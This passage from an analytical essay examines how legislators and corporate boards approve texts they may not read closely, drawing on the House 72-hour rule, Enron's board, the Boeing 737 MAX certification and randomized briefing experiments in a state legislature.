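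Eric Posner objected that half an hour with a credible expert would teach a legislator far more than the text. He wrote that someone could read the whole US Bankruptcy Code and still not understand it without knowing how courts interpret it and how businesses and lenders respond. Adler agreed that legislators need experts and staff, but compared a legislator to a senior lawyer, who may let juniors draft a court document but must read it before signing. He also said, based on his years at a Washington interest group, that legislative staff spend relatively little time reading proposed bills. Several of Jones's interviewees who said reading was the staff's job were staff themselves, and if Adler is right, relying on staff is less safe than the interviewees suggested.

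Posner's half-hour helps only if the expert is honest, and legislators often hear about a bill from people who want it to pass. Jerry Kopel, a Democrat who served 22 years in the Colorado House of Representatives, read every bill so that he didn't have to depend on them. His son gives an example in the blog post *Some Legislators Do Read Every Bill before Voting*. In 1990, lobbyists backed a bill to expand civil forfeiture, which lets the state take property it connects with a crime. The judiciary committee approved it 12 to 1. Kopel, who no longer sat on that committee, read the bill the weekend before the full House was due to vote. He showed members that it was much harsher than the lobbyists had said, and a solid bipartisan majority voted it down.

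This is a son's account of his father's success. It includes no count of the bills on which Kopel's reading made no difference, and it doesn't show that the House was right to refuse this one. Still, it is awkward for both sides of the argument. The committee members were the specialists Jones wants other members to rely on, and nearly all of them had approved the bill. But one careful reader was enough to change the House's mind, and most of the members who voted no were relying on what Kopel told them. Kopel spent 18 of his 22 years in the minority party, so he often had a political reason to look for faults. An institution might get much of the benefit of Volokh's rule by having at least one opponent of each bill read all of it.

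### Waiting periods and publication

Even a careful reader needs a finished text and time to read it. After Republicans won the House in 2010, they changed its rules so that members and the public would have a bill for three days before the vote. Leaders could satisfy that rule in much less than three full days, for example by releasing a bill on Monday evening and voting on Wednesday morning. Since 2019 the House has required a full 72 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025). Weekends now count towards the total.

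Reading the 1,500 pages of Waxman-Markey would take 50 hours at an assumed two minutes a page. No member could realistically do that in three days, but five staff analysts could divide the bill and finish in ten hours each. A 72-hour wait therefore helps an office that shares the reading more than a member who tries to do it alone. Claims about reading time deserve some caution because they often come from campaigners. For example, OpenTheBooks' *Read The Bill* (2021), which promotes a petition for a 72-hour wait, asserts that "no one has time to read" the large spending bills.

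A simple majority of the House can also waive the 72-hour wait. It usually does this with two procedural resolutions, known as special rules. The first lets the House consider the second on the day it appears, and the second waives the wait and sets the terms of debate. The House can then debate and pass a bill on the day its text comes out.

Special rules are supposed to wait one legislative day, which ends whenever the House adjourns. On 23 June 2016, the Rules Committee presented a special rule at 1:23 a.m. The House adjourned eleven minutes later, met again at 2:30 a.m. for a new legislative day, and took up the rule at 2:33.

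Another gap is that a special rule can automatically amend a bill when the House adopts the rule, without restarting the 72 hours. The Republican majority elected in 2024 adopted a protocol of waiting until the third calendar day after publishing a major amendment of this kind, but this is not a House rule. In practice, the 72-hour rule protects members against haste only when most of them object to being rushed. Supporters of waivers say that the House sometimes has to act quickly, especially at the end of a session.

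The Senate has shorter waits. Its Rule XVII, reproduced in *How Congress Works*, requires a committee's report on a bill to be available to members for two calendar days before the Senate considers the bill. According to the guide to Senate precedents published by the federal printing office (GPO), any senator can also make bills and reports from committees wait one day, though senators can suspend this requirement by unanimous consent or a two-thirds vote.

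When a bill bypasses committee, the Senate doesn't have to wait for a committee report. Senate leaders may check informally whether any senator would object to passing the bill by unanimous consent, a process that the Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* calls hotlining. A senator can then approve the bill without looking at the text, by not objecting.

In November 2026, a group of organisations with differing politics asked the Senate to post bills and amendments online as soon as senators receive them. NPR's *Senators don't always share bill text online before votes* (2026) reports that the public often has to wait for the Congressional Record, which comes out after the legislative day ends. The public may therefore see an amendment offered on the day of a vote only after the vote. The House posts texts and proposed amendments in advance, with rare exceptions.

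The letter's signatories say that Senate staff and interest groups with connections to Senate offices now have reliable access to these texts, but that the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, which analyse policy and spending for Congress, often do not. If so, some of Congress's own analysts may have less chance to check an amendment than the lobbyists who want it. An aide to Alex Padilla, who is expected to chair the committee in charge of Senate rules, told NPR that he was open to input on the idea. John Thune, the Republican leader, did not respond.

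Publication could help even members who never open the text, because journalists and pressure groups may find a problem and tell them about it. A Scottish journalist in Jones's study gave this as a reason not to worry about unread bills. This argument holds only if outsiders can see the text before the vote. Daniel Schuman, who co-wrote the letter, gave NPR an example from 2013, when Congress quietly repealed parts of a popular law on members' financial disclosures and insider trading.

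Requiring several readings of a bill is an older way to slow a legislature down. The findings of S. 328, a recent Senate bill published on govinfo, quote Thomas Jefferson's 1801 manual of procedure, which describes a Senate where the clerk read every bill aloud twice in full. The third reading covered only the title, because by then each senator had a printed copy.

The US Constitution has no such rule, though some state and foreign constitutions do, as Vermeule notes in *The Constitutional Law of Congressional Procedure*. The Illinois constitution requires each house to read a bill by title on three different days. Legislators can avoid the delay by replacing the entire text of a bill that has already had most of its readings. The bill keeps its number and completed readings, although members may have had the new text for only a day. The presiding officers certify that the legislature followed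 the procedure, and the state's courts accept that certificate. A waiting period gives members time to study a document only if it restarts when the document changes in substance.

### What board minutes record

Boards meet in private, so most research on them relies on public events, such as the dismissal of a chief executive, or on what directors later say. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) instead uses detailed minutes from eleven Israeli companies. The state owned nine of them outright and about half of each of the other two. The minutes recorded what each person said and covered one year for each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 items from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, noting what the directors asked, changed and decided.

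| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| The board voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| At least one director opposed the others or abstained | 3.3% of decisions |
| The board asked for more information or a later update | 8% of items |
| The board changed a proposal or took some other initiative | 8.1% of items |
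| The board asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal | 63% of meetings |

The working paper's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but its main text uses that figure for votes that were not unanimous. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach corrected the rate to 2.5% in the abstract of the article they published in 2013. Most of the percentages are averages across companies that differed widely. One board asked for more information on 1% of items and another on 21%.

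The boards had few chances to compare proposals, although according to the models this can be more informative than hearing a drafter praise a single plan. Some directors asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted the chief executive to say which one he preferred. At one company, people inside and outside the firm disagreed about the assumptions behind its accounts, and the board had to choose between two versions with very different results. The directors told the parties to agree on one version and bring it back for approval. They made the choice themselves only after the dispute had lasted several months.

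Some important decisions never came to a vote. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive negotiated with possible replacements, chose one and reported the choice to the board as an update. The board's only formal decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over the contract, but the chief executive had real authority over the choice of partner. In a count of votes, this would appear as one approval without dissent.

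### Why directors so rarely vote no

A board might approve 97.5% of proposals because it never checks them, because the proposals are good, or because the chief executive finds out beforehand what the directors will accept and changes or drops the rest. Suppose he has 100 proposals, changes or drops 20 after talking to directors, and puts the other 80 to a vote. If the board rejects two, the minutes show a rejection rate of 2.5%, even though the directors affected 22 of the 100 proposals. A board that paid no attention and happened to reject one proposal in forty would have the same voting record.

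The minutes contain some evidence of bargaining. Directors often disagreed during discussion, but those in the minority commonly voted with the majority in the end. In two companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too high. One board made its chief executive prepare a new budget with large cuts. The other board approved the budget after its chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence. Its directors had read and understood enough to object, so more information would not have helped them. They gave way because rejecting the budget had become a judgment on the chief executive.

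A board's final vote can show little about how closely it examined a proposal. At two large companies, the chief executive asked the board to approve a costly early-retirement plan covering many employees. At the first, a director asked what replacing the workers would cost. The chief executive gave a single total without explaining the assumptions, reminded the board that it had approved a similar plan two years earlier, and won approval almost at once, although many directors had joined since then. At the second, the directors received a detailed breakdown of the costs and still wanted to know who would qualify and which kinds of workers the company would hire instead. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after discussing the answers.

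Both boards approved, but only the second made a serious check that could have led it to refuse. The questions directors ask, and whether they wait for the answers before approving, are better evidence of whether a board is rubber-stamping than the number of refusals. Requests for information are also an imperfect measure, because Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach often could not tell whether the directors received what they had asked for.

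Boards voted against the chief executive more often when more directors attended, which may be another sign of bargaining. The likelihood of disagreement with him rose by about 20% with each additional director, and that of a split vote by about 28%. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest that a chief executive may find it harder to win over a larger group before the meeting. But more directors may also attend when they expect an argument.

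The minutes leave out private conversations, where much of this bargaining would take place. The companies were also unusual in that ministers appointed the directors, reappointment did not depend on how the company performed, and most directors earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. They also point out that earlier interview studies, mostly of large American companies, found similar deference. Myles Mace, for example, concluded in 1971 that directors seldom ask discerning questions.

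Boards sometimes acted against a chief executive without voting down a proposal. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so during the year studied. In at least two of these cases the board had pushed him out, though his departure could have looked voluntary. One of these chief executives was good at starting projects but poor at running the company from day to day. As the operating figures worsened, he stopped reporting them to the board. The directors took many months to agree that he should go, and several of them then told him so privately. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

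## Inquiries into approvals that went wrong

Board minutes leave out private conversations, but after a disaster investigators can often recover some of these by obtaining emails and questioning the senders. Journalists do similar work when legislators disown a measure they passed. In the three main cases below, someone objected before the approval took effect, but the objection either never reached the approvers or did not change their minds.

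### The AI clause in the 2025 budget bill

On 22 May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained most of President Trump's domestic programme. One clause barred states from enforcing most laws that regulate artificial intelligence for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and wrote on 3 June that she had not known about the clause and would otherwise have voted no. According to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025), Mike Flood of Nebraska also admitted that he had not known about a provision limiting judges' power to hold people in contempt for disobeying court orders. The bill passed by a single vote, so a no vote from either of them would have defeated it.

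Members had about eight hours overnight with the final text of the 1,037-page bill. Reading it all at two minutes a page would have taken nearly 35 hours. But the late release of the text does not explain why Greene missed the AI clause. The clause was only 450 words long (Tuquero, 2025), and an association of state securities regulators had written to Congress about it on 16 May. The contempt provision had left committee three weeks before the vote. A staff analyst with a list of the subjects that mattered to each member could probably have found both provisions.

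Democrats also repeatedly objected to the AI clause during the debate. Jerry Kopel had persuaded Colorado's House to reject a forfeiture bill while he was in the minority, but this bill was the centrepiece of the president's programme. Republicans expected Democrats to oppose it whatever it contained, so a Democrat's warning about one clause gave them little reason to examine that clause.

The two members may also have known more than they said. Claiming ignorance lets a member keep credit for the popular parts of a bill while avoiding blame for the rest, and The New York Times calls the complaint that a bill was too big a "politically expedient excuse". Flood made his admission to a hostile crowd in his district. Still, both members asked Republican senators to remove the provisions, which they had less reason to do if they only wanted an excuse.

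On 5 June, the Senate commerce committee proposed enforcing the AI clause's ban by denying broadband grants to states that refused to suspend their AI laws. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, argued that fifty sets of state rules would drive developers abroad and help China. The Markup reports that senators later cut the ban to five years and limited it to states seeking a share of $500 million in new funding. The full Senate then voted 99 to 1 to delete the clause.

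Fewer senators probably disliked the clause than voted against it. Democrats were united against it and the Republican majority was small, so a few Republican dissenters could defeat it. Once they had, the other Republicans had little to gain by defending it.

Sending the bill to a second chamber had three advantages that a second House vote the next morning would have lacked. It gave opponents time to organise. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all fifty states wrote to Congress against the clause, and groups as different as the Teamsters union and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it. Senators could vote on the clause by itself, whereas a House member who disliked it had to weigh it against tax cuts and everything else in the bill. The Senate's rules for this kind of budget bill also require each provision to affect federal revenues directly, and the AI clause might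 have failed that test.

The Senate was better informed than the House when it voted, but this does not show whether the clause was a good idea, because a well-informed legislature could also have accepted Cruz's argument.

### Enron's partnerships

Enron, a Houston energy trading company, ranked as the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined the collapse for Enron's own board. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* in July 2002, after its staff had interviewed 13 directors and obtained more than a million pages of documents.

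Enron needed a good credit rating to trade, so it wanted its accounts to show less debt and steadier profits. Selling power plants and other investments would help, but outside buyers were hard to find. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, offered to run private investment funds that would buy these assets. This put him on both sides of each sale, because he and the funds' other investors would benefit if Enron sold at a low price. The company's code of conduct prohibited this arrangement, so Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, waived the rule and asked the board to ratify his decision.

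The board approved the first fund, LJM1, on 28 June 1999 in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new company jet and a power plant in the Middle East. The directors had received the papers on LJM1 three days earlier.

Enron's directors approved a larger fund, LJM2, that October. The Senate subcommittee found little debate or independent inquiry, but Powers and colleagues report that the directors discussed Fastow's conflict of interest at length and saw a legitimate advantage, since a buyer who already knew the assets could move faster and at lower cost. Fastow seems to have expected the board to approve, as his bankers released the document inviting outsiders to invest in LJM2 the day after the vote. The document named two more Enron finance officers as participants, although neither had permission, and advertised their access to inside information. One director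 received a copy and threw it away without reading it.

Enron's directors had expertise. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the Audit Committee, was a former accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school. Yet in May 2000 the board approved the first of the Raptors, a set of companies meant to hedge Enron's investments by paying out if those investments lost value. The Raptor relied on Enron's own shares to pay, so it could fail if the shares and the investments fell together. Handwritten notes from the committee meeting record that the arrangement did "not transfer economic risk", so a director could have asked what it was protecting Enron from.

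#### The controls

Enron's directors told Senate staff that Fastow's conflict of interest had not troubled them because there were controls on it. Enron's managers and board added more controls over time, and Powers and colleagues traced what happened to each one.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer and chief risk officer approve every deal | One mainly checked that other staff had signed, and the other mainly assessed Enron's risk |
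| Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, also approves every deal | He said he would sign if the other two had, and his signature is missing from many forms |
| Nobody who reports to Fastow negotiates for Enron | Fastow's subordinates did so in at least 13 deals |
| Staff complete a special approval form for each deal | The forms had boxes ticked in advance, and some deals closed before staff finished them |
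| A board committee reviews Fastow's earnings from the funds | No review took place until October 2001, after newspapers had written about the funds |
| The Audit Committee reviews the past year's deals | It held two reviews, each reportedly lasting 10 to 15 minutes |

The three senior signatures were less independent than they looked, because Skilling relied on the two officers and the accounting officer relied on staff below him. The extra signatures therefore added little. In March 2000 Jeff McMahon, the treasurer, complained to Skilling that he was negotiating against his own boss and felt under pressure to accept bad deals. Skilling remembered the conversation as being about McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to another job in the company, and neither man told the board.

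The first review by Enron's Audit Committee, in February 2000, covered eight deals listed on a single sheet, with no more than ten words describing each. It lasted 10 to 15 minutes, or less than two minutes a deal. The Senate subcommittee puts the reviews at 15 to 30 minutes, which would still be less than four minutes a deal. The approval forms were only a few pages long and would have given members the main terms, but no member ever asked for one. Spending longer on the list alone would not have helped much, because it left out two of the year's ten deals and did not show what Fastow's funds had gained.

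Fastow's earnings would have been easier to check. He told directors that he spent about three hours a week on the funds, and many of them expected his pay to be modest. Partnership tax forms later showed that his capital in the funds had grown by more than $31 million in two years. Powers and Troubh thought the board could reasonably have asked him for his tax return.

Even if applied carefully, the controls might not have protected Enron, because most of them aimed to get it a fair price, and in several of the deals it is unclear whether anything was really being sold. Powers and Troubh concluded that the board should have refused a conflict of interest that needed so many controls. Instead, the controls made the conflict easier to approve, just as a sunset clause can make a doubtful law easier to pass.

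#### Why the auditor's approval was weak evidence

The directors also relied on Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and gave it a clean opinion every year. Andersen had helped design many of the deals it was reviewing. CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) puts Andersen's fees for advice on the partnerships at $5.7 million. Auditors who objected would have had to criticise their own firm's work and risk losing a large client.

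Andersen's approval also covered less than the board's, because an auditor can accept the accounting for a deal it thinks unwise. In May 1999, before the board had voted on LJM1, an Andersen accounting specialist wrote to David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, that a fund managed by the chief financial officer was a terrible idea from a business point of view. He asked why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. Duncan agreed and replied that Andersen would insist on board approval before accepting the fund. Andersen therefore treated the board's approval as a safeguard, and several directors regarded Andersen's involvement the same way.

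Andersen gave the board some warning. In February 1999 it handed the Audit Committee a page that rated several of Enron's accounting issues as high risk. A lawyer for one of the auditors present said the auditors had described some practices as "at the edge". Jaedicke did not remember hearing that Enron's practices pushed limits, and testified that the auditors usually expressed comfort when asked. Andersen was facing criminal charges when its side gave this account, so it had a reason to emphasise its warnings. But the page supports the claim that it warned the board, and no director asked for a second opinion after seeing it.

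Two years later the auditors were less open. On 5 February 2001, fourteen Andersen partners discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and whether to keep Enron as a client. A week later, two partners who had reportedly been at that meeting met Enron's Audit Committee. Duncan reported no material weaknesses in Enron's controls, and Powers and colleagues found no evidence that either partner mentioned the concerns discussed on 5 February.

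#### The directors' defence

All 13 Enron directors whom Senate staff interviewed denied that the board had failed in its duties. They said that they had reasonably relied on managers, auditors and lawyers, and that these people had misled them. Their lawyer argued that outside directors have full-time jobs elsewhere and that the law lets them rely on advisers (Babineck, *Taking stock of Enron's board*). A witness speaking for the Audit Committee testified that it could not function without full and accurate information (CNN, 2002).

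The directors lacked important facts. Fastow told them in May 2000 that LJM2 expected a return of about 18% on its investments, but five months later he showed his investors a figure of 51%. Nobody told the board that two of the Raptors owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay, or that the shortfall later reached about $500 million.

This defence is strongest for 2001, when managers were hiding those losses. It is weakest for the original decision to let Fastow run the funds, because the directors already knew about his conflict of interest. It also doesn't excuse the short reviews, because the board had accepted the conflict on condition that its committees watched the deals, and the committees could have discovered some of the missing facts by asking for documents.

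### Fairness opinions

Some directors told Senate staff that they also approved LJM1 so quickly because an outside accounting firm had given an opinion that the partnership's first deal was fair to Enron. PricewaterhouseCoopers did not deliver that opinion until August 1999, about seven weeks after the deal took effect, so it could not have led the board to refuse the deal. Powers and colleagues say the directors knew in June that an opinion would follow, but the Senate subcommittee found no mention of it in the board's papers.

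Trans Union's directors approved the company's sale without an outside opinion on whether the price was fair. After *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, many boards began to buy one, known as a fairness opinion, from an investment bank before agreeing to a merger. Directors can then show that they relied on an expert if shareholders sue, but the opinion does not cover whether another buyer would pay more or whether the company should be for sale at all.

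A board learns more from a bank's favourable opinion if the bank readily refuses to endorse bad deals. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed deals are bad, and that banks endorse 95% of the good ones. If they also endorse 85% of the bad ones, about 9% of the endorsed deals are bad, only slightly less than the 10% among all proposed deals. If they endorse only 30% of the bad ones, the share falls to 3.4%. A bank that earns most of its fee only when the deal closes has a reason to endorse bad deals too. A board could learn more by asking how often the bank has declined to give an opinion, though clients who expect a refusal may never make a formal request.

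Comparing deals with and without opinions would not show whether opinions help, because boards have most reason to buy one when they expect a legal challenge. The deals with opinions may therefore have been more doubtful from the start.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

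The main source here is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of its evidence comes from Boeing's emails and records, which are harder to dismiss than the staff's conclusions.

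Boeing needed MCAS because it had fitted larger engines to an old design. The new engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made the aircraft more likely to pitch up in certain manoeuvres. MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

#### Reviewers who worked for the drafter

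The FAA delegates much of its checking to authorised representatives, Boeing employees permitted to act on its behalf. They know the aircraft well but, unlike a staff analyst, work for the company that drafts the documents. In December 2015 one of them asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing staff also questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Their colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly. The representative did not pass the concerns to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

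For the same reason, the FAA didn't receive an important test result. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in internal documents for years. The delegated reviewers had the right expertise and were close to the problem, but the FAA could use what they knew only if they had to report it.

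#### How Boeing described the software

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

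Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and had described it as new. The House committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the software and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim. But a joint review by several aviation authorities found that the information reached the FAA in fragments and went to separate groups, so no one could easily see what the whole system did. The reviewers thought that FAA specialists who understood the whole system would probably have demanded a separate study of the unusual way MCAS used the tail. An FAA review after the first crash similarly found that an independent reader could not have understood the full system from Boeing's safety assessment. A more diligent official with the same document might therefore have missed the danger too.

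The design also changed during the review. On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a version of MCAS that could activate at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who granted the request did not know about the new version, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. Late amendments cause the same problem in Congress.

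Boeing's approvers also had gaps in their knowledge. The chief project engineer, one of the two managers, did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

#### When the regulator's experts object

FAA managers sometimes overruled staff who had good information, so better information would not have solved every problem. On another aircraft, the 787, Boeing removed copper foil that protected the wing fuel tanks from lightning, and it built about 40 sets of wings this way before the FAA had approved the change. FAA specialists rejected the change on 22 February 2019, Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later. An official involved told committee staff that building the wings first had made refusal more expensive and so harder. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with building the wings first, since Boeing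 bore the financial risk and could not deliver the aircraft without approval.

The reversal does not prove that the wings were unsafe, since managers may have good reasons to overrule specialists. But on a separate safety question about the MAX, managers overruled 18 FAA officials, and the committee found no persuasive answer to the officials' objections. Both episodes show that expert staff are a limited safeguard, because somebody else may have the final say.

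The FAA also had the power to reverse its approval of the MAX. After the first crash, its emergency directive to airlines did not mention MCAS. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### The limits of learning from inquiries

Inquiries examine approvals because they went wrong. Suppose investigators found that in nine of ten corporate collapses, the board had spent less than 15 minutes on the decisive transaction. This would do little to explain the collapses if the boards of nine in ten healthy companies did the same. Enron's directors could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had dissented, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that dissent was rare on ordinary boards too.

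The House committee calls the two MAX crashes "clear evidence" that the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed, because Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules. But the committee notes that aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades, and the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees then too. The crashes show that delegated review can fail badly. Judging whether it fails more often than review by the FAA's own staff would require counting the safe and unsafe designs that each approved.

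Hindsight also makes warnings easier to recognise. Senate staff charted more than a dozen signs over three years that should have worried Enron's directors. The chart does not include items that looked just as worrying at the time but turned out to be harmless. Herbert Winokur, who chaired Enron's Finance Committee, complained that critics were judging the board's decisions by facts it learned later.

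Objections that people wrote down beforehand are less open to this complaint. The Andersen specialist criticised Fastow's fund before the board approved it, and the Boeing representative asked about the single sensor almost three years before the first crash. But these objections are weaker evidence than they seem, because investigators found them by searching the files of failures. Similar emails may exist about ventures that succeeded, but nobody has looked for them.

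A single failure also usually has too many causes to show which safeguard would have prevented it. The report to Enron's board, quoted in Salon (2002), lists causes including "a flawed idea", self-enrichment, badly designed controls, inattentive oversight and accounting mistakes. It is unclear whether correcting any one of them would have saved the company.

Investigators may have interests too. Winokur sat on the three-member panel that examined Enron for its board, although he took no part in the panel's judgments about the directors. Andersen dismissed the result as a "self-review" that shifted blame to others, a view that also served Andersen's interests. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), a member of Congress pointed out that the panel could not compel anyone to testify. Neither Fastow nor Andersen's staff would give it interviews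 about the main events. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but their members also have an interest in impressing voters.

Inquiries could reduce some of these problems by examining comparable decisions that turned out well. The Senate subcommittee came across a possible example when Jaedicke testified that another board on which he served had considered a similar fund, also to be run by a senior executive. He had been ready to support it, but it did not go ahead. The subcommittee mentions this in a footnote and does not explain what stopped the fund.

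## Field and natural experiments with legislative staff and research

Investigators of a failed approval can only guess what the approvers would have done with better information. Researchers can test this by briefing legislators on some bills, chosen at random, and not on others, as the political scientist Adam Zelizer did in a state legislature. Others have looked for events in Congress that gave some members more expertise, or took it away, for reasons unrelated to how they meant to vote.

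### Randomly assigned briefings

In 2015 Zelizer worked as an intern for a state legislature's veterans' caucus, an informal group of members, often from both parties, who share an interest. He does not name the legislature, which met part-time, gave its members few staff and had no committee on veterans' affairs. Zelizer prepared research on 16 bills, nearly all the veterans' legislation proposed that session, and briefed 76 of the 99 members of the lower house, almost all in person. For each member he picked four of the 16 bills at random and discussed only those. In an interview for *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022), he said covering all four took about 15 minutes.

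Members also received a one-page report on each of their four bills. One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying once a student had taken a set number of courses. Students training as military officers reached the limit early because they take extra courses, which the bill would have excluded from the count. The report explained the current law, the problem and the proposed change, and put the cost at more than $200,000 a year. The bill did not pass, probably because of that cost.

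Zelizer then counted how often members cosponsored the bills, which means publicly adding their names in support. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) reports that members cosponsored 8.1% of the bills he had not briefed them on and 13.5% of those he had. Because the briefings were randomly assigned, the difference is unlikely to reflect members asking for information on bills they already liked. His article on the experiment, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), describes this as a 60% increase, but the base was low. The 304 briefings produced about 16 extra cosponsorships, and the true increase could plausibly be between 1 and 10 percentage points.

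Zelizer found that the briefings had almost the same effect on bills that reached the floor as on the rest. This suggests that they did more than remind members that the bills existed, since every member would have noticed the bills that reached the floor anyway. The comparison is rough because only six of the 16 bills got that far.

Weaker evidence from the same legislature supports the same conclusion. The legislature closed its joint committee on veterans' affairs during a general reorganisation. The median House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills in the two years before the closure and 4.7% in the two years after. Support for other bills did not fall in the same way. Members who lost a source of information seem to have become more reluctant to commit themselves.

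#### The bill with a mistake in it

The extra signatures do not show that members made better decisions. Most of the briefings presented the bills favorably, and nobody assessed whether the bills deserved the added support. Only one bill provides any evidence on whether briefings help members catch a fault. It contained a drafting error serious enough to turn powerful lobbyists against it, and Zelizer's briefings on it were critical. About 76% of the members he had briefed on this bill voted for it, compared with 93% of those he had not.

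Zelizer finds this reassuring because it shows that members will withhold support when they learn of a flaw. But the sponsor had corrected the error by the time the House voted. The briefed members may have withheld support because of an error that was no longer in the bill. They may also have lost confidence in the sponsor or doubted the bill for some other reason. A briefing covers one version of a document, so a member who remembers it after an amendment can be worse informed than one who never heard it. Only about 20 members received this briefing, and Zelizer acknowledges that he singled out the bill after seeing what had happened to it.

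The briefings worked mainly on members who already tended to cosponsor the same sponsor's other bills. Among members of average closeness to the sponsor, a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate from 5.1% to 10.7%. Among those furthest from the sponsor, it made little difference. Models of expert advice predict something like this, because people learn more from advisers who share their goals. Zelizer also gives a simpler explanation, that a member who is nearly willing to sign needs only a small push. Under either explanation, the briefings mostly turned likely supporters into cosponsors, which is different from helping members identify the bills they should refuse.

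### Following an officemate

Legislators often decide by following a colleague, which political scientists call cue-taking. It is hard to measure because colleagues who vote together may already agree. Zelizer could separate the two in the legislature he studied because most members shared an office suite with one or two others, and the bills each member heard about were chosen at random. The bills a member's officemate heard about were therefore random too.

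Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 with 81 members and another 16 bills, and combined the results of the two years. In his dissertation, members cosponsored 10.4% of bills when neither they nor an officemate had received a briefing. Receiving a briefing raised this rate by an estimated 4.5 percentage points. When only the officemate received one, the rate rose by an estimated 3.5 points, nearly 80% as much. In the 2022 interview, Zelizer put this proportion at about 60%. Both figures are ratios of two imprecise estimates, so the difference between them matters little. The published version, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, concludes that cue-taking affects a large percentage of legislators' positions.

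Officemates passed on only some of what they heard. Briefing one member raised the officemate's cosponsorship by 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor, but had almost no effect on bills that died in committee. In a summary on a London School of Economics blog, Zelizer writes that members began acting on their own briefings in about the eighth or ninth week of the session, and their officemates followed from about the tenth or twelfth. He thinks members watched what their colleagues did and copied it once they had to decide.

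If he is right, cue-taking will spread mistakes as easily as knowledge, because a member who copies a colleague's signature does not learn the reasons for it and cannot tell whether the colleague misread the report. Suppose that five members each have an 80% chance of judging a bill correctly. If they judge it separately, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, even though the unanimous vote looks more convincing. Copying does harm in this case because it replaces the judgment of members who could have checked the bill themselves. It helps if those four know nothing about the bill and would otherwise toss a coin, since the majority would then be right only 61% of the time without copying.

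When both officemates had received a briefing on the same bill, cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points, more than the two separate effects added together. Talking it over may have settled their remaining doubts. Each may also have mistaken the other's agreement for independent confirmation, even though both had heard the same research from the same intern. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The second, if true, would be a reason to worry about institutions where several approvers rely on one analyst.

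#### Cues in Congress

No one has randomly briefed members of Congress in this way, but some of them acquire expertise at unpredictable moments. Between 1979 and 2015, 289 members joined a committee mid-session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved to another committee. *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, by Fong, examines how their colleagues then voted on that committee's bills. Fong focused on pairs made up of a new committee member and a colleague who had often cosponsored that member's bills, and compared them with similar pairs in which neither legislator had joined the committee.

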